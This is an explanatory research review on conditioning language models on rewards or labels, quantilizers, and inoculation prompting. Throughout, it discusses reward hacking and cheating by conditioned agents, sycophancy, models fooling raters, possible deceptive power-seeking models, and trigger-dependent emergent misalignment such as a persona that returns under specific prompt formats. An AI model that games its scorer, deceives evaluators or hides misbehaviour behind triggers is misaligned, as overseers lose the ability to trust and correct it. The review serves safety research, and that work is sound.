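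Another reason is that a program can often check results in mathematics and programming, so a written review adds less when correctness is the main concern. Li and colleagues also point out that online methods can improve on a fixed dataset. That explains why developers prefer PPO to fine-tuning on old data, but not why they prefer it to Quark, which also generates new samples. A simpler explanation for that choice is that Quark performed about as well as PPO in tests and used only slightly fewer resources, so developers with a working reinforcement learning system have little reason to replace it. Most of the direct comparisons also used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they provide little evidence of how conditioning would perform in the largest models.

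### Learning from wrong reviews

Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained on critiques may learn to follow them even when they are wrong. They connect this with *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to go along with what a user says. The risk is clearest when a model learns to revise a draft in response to criticism. If every revision in the training data follows the critique, the data contains no examples of rejecting a bad one.

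At run time, the review in a feedback-conditional policy's prompt is a request for good work rather than a comment on an existing draft, so the policy has no mistaken advice to follow. Wrong reviews instead cause harm during training. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions correctly, and another 5% of its answers contain a mistake that the reviewer always misses. If the reviewer catches all the other errors, 5 of every 35 praised answers are wrong. A model conditioned exactly on praise would make that mistake 14% of the time instead of 5%, and further rounds with the same reviewer would not correct it.

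Luo and colleagues come closest to addressing unreliable feedback when they say that feedback must be non-deceptive but does not have to be detailed or expert. In their test, the model trained on casual comments in the style of an ordinary user averaged 2.5 points lower in mathematics than with professional-style reviews, but still 5.8 points higher than before training. However, the simulated users had the reference answer in their instructions, so the test varied the style of the feedback much more than its accuracy. ALT's experiment with contradictory comments from GPT-3.5 is more relevant to unreliable reviewers, and the training failed in that experiment.

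Tayal and colleagues suggest training separate models to find errors, and recording the source of each piece of feedback so that a system can estimate how reliable it is. A developer could also include the reviewer's reliability in the label, then ask the model for answers that a reliable reviewer would praise.

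## Safety arguments: is conditioning on reward safer than maximising it?

A reward model's mistakes can harm any system trained on its scores, but the amount of harm may depend on how the system uses those scores. A maximiser tends to find the mistakes because it searches for the behaviour with the highest score, whereas a conditioned model imitates behaviour that has already earned a high score. Some AI safety researchers therefore argue that conditioning is safer, but their case is mostly theoretical, and experiments have tested only parts of it.

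### The case for conditioning

Sam Marks made this argument in 2022, in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, using an analogy with cat pictures. If a program adjusts an image to maximise a classifier's confidence that it shows a cat, the result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. An image generator prompted for a cat produces a normal picture, because it samples images like those it was trained on. Similarly, Marks expects that an agent that optimises the world for a score may produce a very strange world, while one that imitates high-scoring people should mostly do normal things that happen to score well.

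Human recordings also reflect values that the score leaves out. If nobody in the recordings knocks over a vase, a model trained on them is unlikely to do so, even if the score ignores vases. Cheating, deception and resisting shutdown should be rare for the same reason. The agent also learns offline, so it does no damage while it is still learning. Marks notes that other offline and imitation methods share some of these advantages. Filtered behaviour cloning should have nearly all of them.

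An agent that imitates people cannot do much better than the best of them. Marks therefore wants it to keep training on its own episodes, as the Online Decision Transformer does. A new way of cheating would at first be rare in the stored episodes, so the agent should adopt it slowly, giving people time to notice and penalise it.

Conditioning should also keep a language model's replies varied, which helps a user who wants several drafts to choose from. A maximiser with a weak penalty drops every style of reply except the best-scoring ones, whereas a conditioned model keeps each style that earns the requested score, in roughly its original proportion. The user can also request a high score that human writers regularly achieve, since the very highest scores are more likely to come from replies that exploit the raters' weaknesses.

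### Three ways to ask for a high reward

The agent's safety depends on how the user chooses the target score. Marks distinguishes between requesting a fixed score, requesting a top percentile of the scores seen so far, and sampling the target with exponential weights, as Kumar, Peng and Levine do.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 episodes. In 999 of them the agent behaved honestly and scored between 0 and 10, and in one it cheated and scored 100. A perfectly trained model would then cheat at these rates:

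| Request | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|
| None (imitate everything) | 0.1% |
| A score of 8 | 0% |
| A score in the top 5% | 2% |
| Exponential weights, β = 10 | at least 89% |

With exponential weights, the cheating episode has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, while the honest ones together have at most 999 × e, or about 2,700. The same weights define the ideal result of RLHF with a KL penalty, so a conditioned model can be just as dangerous as one trained by RLHF. Marks is most nervous about this request and most hopeful about the percentile. Asking for a fixed score is the most cautious of the three, but it gives the agent no reason to improve once it can reach that score. All three requests assume that the agent achieves what the user asks for, and decision transformers often don't.

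### The quantilizer bound

A *quantilizer* is an agent that samples from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which focuses on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her results.

Let D(a) be the probability of an action a in the trusted distribution, which might describe what people do. The quantilizer discards the worst-scoring 1 − q of this distribution and scales up the rest, so it takes any action with probability at most D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

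expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.05, the expected harm is at most 20 times that of people doing the same tasks. If people cause an accident in one task out of 10,000, an agent that samples from their best-scoring 5% of actions causes accidents in at most 20 out of 10,000. The worst case occurs when every accident comes from an action scoring in the top 5%. The bound holds however wrong the score is, because the proof doesn't use the score. Taylor also showed that quantilizers obtain the best score of all strategies that keep harm within such a limit.

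A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer that samples from the top 5% of human actions has a KL divergence of ln 20, or about 3.0, from the human policy. If people choose an action once in 10,000 times, this quantilizer can choose it at most 0.2% of the time, but another policy with the same divergence could choose it up to 40% of the time.

Bayes' rule gives a similar bound for conditioning on any label. Conditioning can raise a text's probability by a factor of at most 1/P(label), where P(label) is the label's overall frequency, because the chance that a text has the label cannot exceed 1. Asking for a label that half the texts carry can at most double any expected harm, but asking for an exact score that appears once in 10,000 texts could multiply it by 10,000. A user who wants a percentile should therefore ask for the whole range above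 the threshold, not the threshold score itself. A score that no text has received has a frequency of zero, so there is no bound.

The same limit holds for whole episodes when the environment is deterministic. It can fail in a random environment, because after bad luck the agent may be able to reach the original target only through rare, risky actions.

### Choosing how hard to optimise

The bound does not say which q to use. One proposal is to base it on how reliable the score is, so that the agent optimises less when the score is less trustworthy. Suppose the scores of ordinary behaviour are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are wrong by ε on average. The average score of the top fraction q is 1 − q/2. Treating the error as the harm in Taylor's bound, the average error among the selected actions is at most ε/q, so

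average true value ≥ 1 − q/2 − ε/q.

The right-hand side is largest when q = √(2ε). If ε is 0.01, the best choice is to sample from the top 14%, which guarantees a true value of 0.86. Sampling from the top 5% guarantees only 0.78, and sampling from the top 1% guarantees nothing. With a scorer a hundred times as accurate, the best choice would be the top 1.4%.

This replaces an arbitrary setting with a measurement, but someone has to make the measurement, and the result applies only to behaviour similar to the behaviour they measured. Developers would also be tempted to lower q whenever they wanted better performance, since each small step adds little risk.

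### More power, less protection

Adam Jermyn objects in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that the bound weakens as the agent becomes more capable. Imitating an ordinary biologist is safe but won't produce a breakthrough. Selecting the best of a million attempts might, but the bound then allows a millionfold increase in harm. Selecting by sampling also takes a lot of compute, because all million attempts must be generated.

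Jermyn also worries that a language model asked for exceptionally good research may imitate an AI system instead of a person. Such a request makes it more likely that the imagined author is unusually capable. If the request is extreme enough, the most plausible author may be an AI, perhaps a deceptive one posing as a biologist.

One reply to the post argues that quantilizers were meant only to be safer than a maximiser, which has no such bound, and not safer than the distribution they start from. The factor of a million is also a worst case. Selection adds no harm if harmful attempts are no more common among high scores than among low ones. On the computation required, Marks replied that a model trained on scored examples can learn to produce the top 5% directly, without sampling and discarding the rest. In practice the model may learn this poorly, as Luo and colleagues' model did in mathematics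 before it was trained on fresh samples.

However, harm often rises with the score. If the best-scoring behaviour exploits a flaw in the scorer, it is dangerous whether an agent finds it by maximising or by conditioning. Suppose one recorded episode in 1,000 involves cheating, and cheating always scores higher than honest play. Cheating episodes then make up 2% of the top 5% of episodes, 10% of the top 1% and all of the top 0.1%. Conditioning helps only if the user does not ask for too high a score and the data contain few cheating episodes. Careful human demonstrations may contain few, but this is less likely for text from the internet or episodes recorded from a reinforcement learning agent.

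Repetition weakens the guarantee further, and MIRI reports that quantilizers can behave badly in repeated games. Several slightly unusual choices can add up to something that no person would do. An agent that picks separately from the top 5% on each of three days can make a particular three-day plan up to 20³ = 8,000 times as likely as it was in the human data.

### Training on its own episodes

Further training on the agent's own behaviour changes the distribution that was supposed to be trusted, though Marks argues that the change would be slow. Suppose the agent's memory holds 10,000 episodes, the agent is conditioned on a score in the top 5%, and it has just cheated by accident for the first time. The model is trained to imitate the best 500 episodes. Only one of them involves cheating, so a policy that always cheated would fit them very badly.

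The writer gwern disagreed in the comments, arguing that if scores have always been close to 100 and one episode suddenly earns 10,000, a capable model might revise its estimate of which scores are possible and immediately change its behaviour. A cheat that gives the agent enough control could also let it hit any requested score exactly, giving even an agent asked for a moderate score a reason to cheat. Marks replied that both points misdescribe the method, because the program, not the model, calculates the target from the stored episodes, and the model learns to imitate the behaviour in past episodes with the requested score, not to maximise its chance of obtaining that score.

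Marks's reply is right about a perfectly trained model, but even then cheating soon becomes common. After the first accident, the agent cheats in one episode out of 500. Once 10,000 new episodes have replaced the old ones, about 20 are cheats, or 4% of the top 500. After the next replacement, about 400 are cheats, or 80% of the top 500, and after that the agent always cheats. Until then, each round multiplies the share by 20, the same factor as in the quantilizer bound.

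People would have about 420 cheating episodes in which to notice the problem before it became the agent's usual behaviour. Looking at the highest-scoring episodes would reveal it sooner, provided that the cheating is visible to whoever looks. Marks suggests always keeping some human episodes in the memory, for example half. Here, that reduces the growth in cheating from a factor of 20 to 10 per round, and cheating still takes over in the third round. Giving the cheating episodes a low score stops it, so the scheme depends on people or a reward model recognising them. Luo and colleagues encountered a similar loop with praise for brevity.

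### What the model is predicting

All these arguments assume that the trained model imitates its data. Training rewards accurate predictions but doesn't determine how the model produces them. A model could predict well during training while pursuing a goal of its own that shows up only in new situations. Marks concedes that conditioning does not address this problem.

*Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, is more optimistic. They argue that prediction should be easier to instil than any other objective they know of, because it is so simple. But they also list what a large language model might be doing internally, and the possibilities range from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power.

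They treat a pretrained model as a predictor of the text that the world might produce, and a prompt as evidence about that world. Evidence supports inferences about the past as well as the future. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. Similarly, the model can infer something about the writer from a prompt that begins with a brilliant proof.

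The *RLHF conditioning hypothesis* extends this account to fine-tuning. It holds that a model trained with RLHF behaves as the original model would if given further evidence, for instance that a helpful expert wrote the reply. The mathematics of the KL penalty shows that this is the ideal result of training, and the hypothesis is that the models developers actually obtain behave this way too. If it is true, the main safety question is what evidence the training has supplied. A model that predicts a trustworthy expert would be fairly safe, unlike one that predicts a malicious AI. Developers write a prompt themselves, but in RLHF they choose only the reward, and several different authors could have written the replies that earn it. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether prediction is the best way to understand models trained with RLHF.

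In addition, a predictor can condition only on evidence that somebody could observe. Hubinger and colleagues borrow the example of a camera that monitors a diamond. The futures in which the camera shows the diamond include some in which a thief has taken it and put a picture of it in front of the lens. A high score is also an observation, and the replies that would earn one include some that would fool the rater.

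The hypothesis can be tested only if the evidence on which the original model is supposedly conditioned is simple enough to state in advance. Otherwise, as long as the fine-tuned model writes only texts that the original could have written, some contrived evidence will turn one distribution into the other. With the evidence stated, the hypothesis predicts that two replies with equal rewards should keep their original relative frequencies, because the weights exp(r/β) are the same for both. If the original model produced one reply three times as often as the other, so should the fine-tuned model. If RLHF instead makes the model use a single phrasing among many equally good ones, the model is not this conditioned predictor. Abilities or aims that the original model would not show under any natural description of the author would also be evidence against the hypothesis.

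The strength of the penalty, β, also matters. If the reward is the logarithm of a likelihood, training with β = 1 counts the evidence once, and training with β = 0.02 counts it 50 times. A model trained with a very weak penalty would therefore be an overconfident predictor at best.

### Quantilizers against misleading scores

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilizers on three games with deliberately misleading scores. In Mountain Car, the agent was supposed to drive to the finish, but the score measured how far to the right it was. In Hopper, the robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the score measured how far it leant forwards. Video Pinball used the game's own score, but the agent was not supposed to earn points by trapping the ball between two bumpers.

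Carey built the quantilizers by filtered behaviour cloning on human recordings, from 380 for Video Pinball to more than 3,800 for Hopper. Reinforcement learning agents trained on the same scores exploited them as expected. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the robot leant forwards until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

On the true objective, the quantilizers beat these agents in all three games. However, only the Hopper quantilizer that copied the best 1% of recordings clearly beat plain imitation of all the recordings, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it. Most of the safety therefore came from imitating people, and selecting high scores usually added nothing.

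Carey also extended Taylor's theory. The guarantee holds even if the score overstates how good an action is by any amount, as long as it can understate it only by a limited amount. If the score can be wrong without limit in both directions, only plain imitation has any guarantee. Of the three games, only Video Pinball met the requirement, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. The agents learnt from fixed recordings, so the experiment does not show what happens when a quantilizer trains on its own episodes.

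### Describing the evaluator

A label can describe the evaluator as well as its judgement. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tell the model during training how its evaluator is flawed. At run time they tell it that the evaluator is good, even though no training example came from such an evaluator. They hope the model will infer from the pattern of flawed evaluators how a better one would judge.

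Harris and colleagues' first experiment was on political bias. A language model wrote responses to political prompts from four points of view, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on about 6,300 examples. During training, each prompt carried a label describing the evaluator's point of view. At run time, the label described an unbiased evaluator. They tested the model on 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair asking about one topic from opposite sides, and another language model judged whether the two responses were equally good.

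| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8% |

Correct labels undid almost half the damage, while shuffled labels had no effect, so the label's meaning matters and not just the extra text. Still, the model would have been more even-handed without any of this training. The judge model came from the same family as the model that wrote the training data, which Harris and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced the scores.

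The second experiment tested sycophancy. A user gave an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter model had to say whether the answer was right. The model was trained with PPO on a flawed reward. If the user was wrong, saying so earned 1, while agreeing earned an amount s between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which ranged from 33% to 100% in training and was 0% at run time.

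The labelled model wrongly agreed with the user in 21.6% of cases, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with shuffled ones. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% and 48.4%. The rates of wrong agreement appear to be shares of all questions, and users were wrong on half of these, so the unlabelled model probably agreed with nearly every wrong answer. Six of the nine training runs with labels learnt to use them, and the other three remained sycophantic.

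This experiment required less extrapolation than it may seem to. In half the training examples, s was below 1, and correcting a mistaken user earned more reward than agreeing. The label indicated when honesty earned more reward, and the test extended that pattern from 33% to 0%. Without the label, agreeing with a wrong answer earned as much reward on average as correcting it, so the reward gave no incentive to stop agreeing. The result shows that labels can recover useful feedback from a mixture of good and bad evaluators, but it is weaker evidence about a flaw that all the evaluators share.

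Harris and colleagues consider two objections. The first is that a developer may describe the evaluators wrongly, and the model would then learn from the wrong description. They answer that describing the flaws in feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. The second is that the model might ignore a description of an ideal evaluator because it has learnt what the real ones reward. They expect the description to have at least some influence, but they are uncertain. They have not yet tested the method on tasks with many steps or compared it with other ways of handling flawed data.

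### Keeping bad behaviour behind a label

A conditioned model learns bad behaviour along with good, and relies on the label to keep them apart. *Inoculation prompting* tests how well this works. The developer adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts and leaves it out at run time. The request acts as a bad label, and safety depends on its absence, whereas in the conditional training of Korbak, Shi and colleagues the user supplies a good token.

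In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programs that cheated by returning the answer to one visible test. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to cheat. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on the visible test, the model cheated less and wrote correct programs more often. With two of the four wordings they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a cheat. A second paper, also titled *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), introduced the same method in the same month.

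The method also worked for sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading correlation in restaurant reviews, but it was sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy test, replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made it far less effective. The prompts that drew out the most bad behaviour before training usually worked best. This fits the predictive account, because bad examples that are fully explained by a request are not evidence that the assistant is bad in general.

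Similar results can appear in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two models given an inoculation prompt exploited a loophole in nearly every training episode but almost never did so once the prompt was removed.

The separation is imperfect, however. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on one narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Inoculation removed most of this behaviour in standard tests, but it returned when the system prompt resembled the one used in training. In one experiment, they trained models to speak as Adolf Hitler when a question had a certain format, using an inoculation prompt that told them to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models almost never claimed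 to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases.

A predictor that conditioned only on the meaning of its prompt would not do the opposite of what the prompt instructs. These models seem to have tied the behaviour partly to the prompt's wording and form, not only to its meaning. With a different inoculation prompt for the same persona, only very similarly worded prompts triggered the behaviour, so the size of the problem varies.

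Training on the model's own outputs, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the leak in some models. GPT-4.1 trained on its own outputs gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the exact inoculation prompt, compared with 21.6% when trained on another model's outputs. It gave none under harmless or opposite prompts. The same change did not help Qwen3-32B. Including the model's reasoning in the training data also reduced the leak but did not remove it.

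A model can learn such a condition even when nobody has added a label. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When 90% of the mix was insecure code, under 0.4% of the model's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%. The format had become a label for bad behaviour, which a standard safety test would not have detected.

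Developers can strengthen the separation with examples of good behaviour under other prompts. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) took a clean 5% of the data, repeated it until it made up a quarter of training, and paired it with many different harmless prompts. Less bad behaviour leaked than with ordinary inoculation in all six of their set-ups. Mislabelling bad examples as clean increased the leak substantially, but mislabelling clean examples as bad did little harm. It is therefore safer to label an uncertain example as bad.

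They also replaced up to half of the bad replies that carried the label with good ones. The bad behaviour elicited by the label fell roughly in proportion, as expected if the model reproduces the mix of replies that carried the label in training.

Any user can type an English label, so it offers little security. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, replaced it with a newly trained token and removed that token before deployment. In their test with reckless sports advice, typing the English label made a model inoculated with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method give misaligned answers 32% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the same model trained with the new token. But the new method hid the behaviour without deleting it, and on two of three models an attacker with access to the weights could search for a strange string of text that brought some of it back. The method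 also failed for sycophancy. Without any label, one inoculated model still agreed with wrong answers 27% of the time, compared with 30% for a model with no inoculation.

Africa and Holmes note that Anthropic used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite work in which inoculation gave only partial protection against cheating in reinforcement learning, a less favourable result than the one in *Countdown-Code*.

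A return-conditioned model carries the same risk because it can produce every level of behaviour in its training data, and an attacker only needs to find the right request. Filtering the data reduces this risk, but labelling it does not.

### The experiments Marks proposed

Marks ended the 2022 essay by proposing experiments that would test the central claim more directly. One would train a conditioned agent on human play in small grid worlds, then let it practise and record when it starts to cheat. In one world, the agent waters tomatoes but can also put a bucket on its head, which makes every tomato look watered. Another experiment would repeat OpenAI's study of learning to summarise from human feedback with a fixed reward model, to see how soon a conditioned model starts writing summaries that score well but people dislike. A third would check whether the agent discovers a known way to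 earn unlimited points in the game Qbert. Marks wanted to compare the results of each experiment with those from ordinary reinforcement learning and KL-penalised fine-tuning.

No one seems to have published a run of any of these experiments in this form. *A library for safety research in conditioning on RLHF tasks* offers code for the summarisation experiment but reports no results. Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran a summarisation experiment, but they measured the quality of the summaries, not the point at which the model began to exploit its scorer. Carey's work on quantilizers comes closest to testing misleading scores, though the quantilizers never learned from practice.

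The tomato experiment would require few resources and could test a specific prediction. If the agent is always conditioned on the top 5% of rewards and the model fits its data well, cheating should become about 20 times as common each time the memory refills. A sudden jump would support gwern's objection, while slower growth would support Marks.
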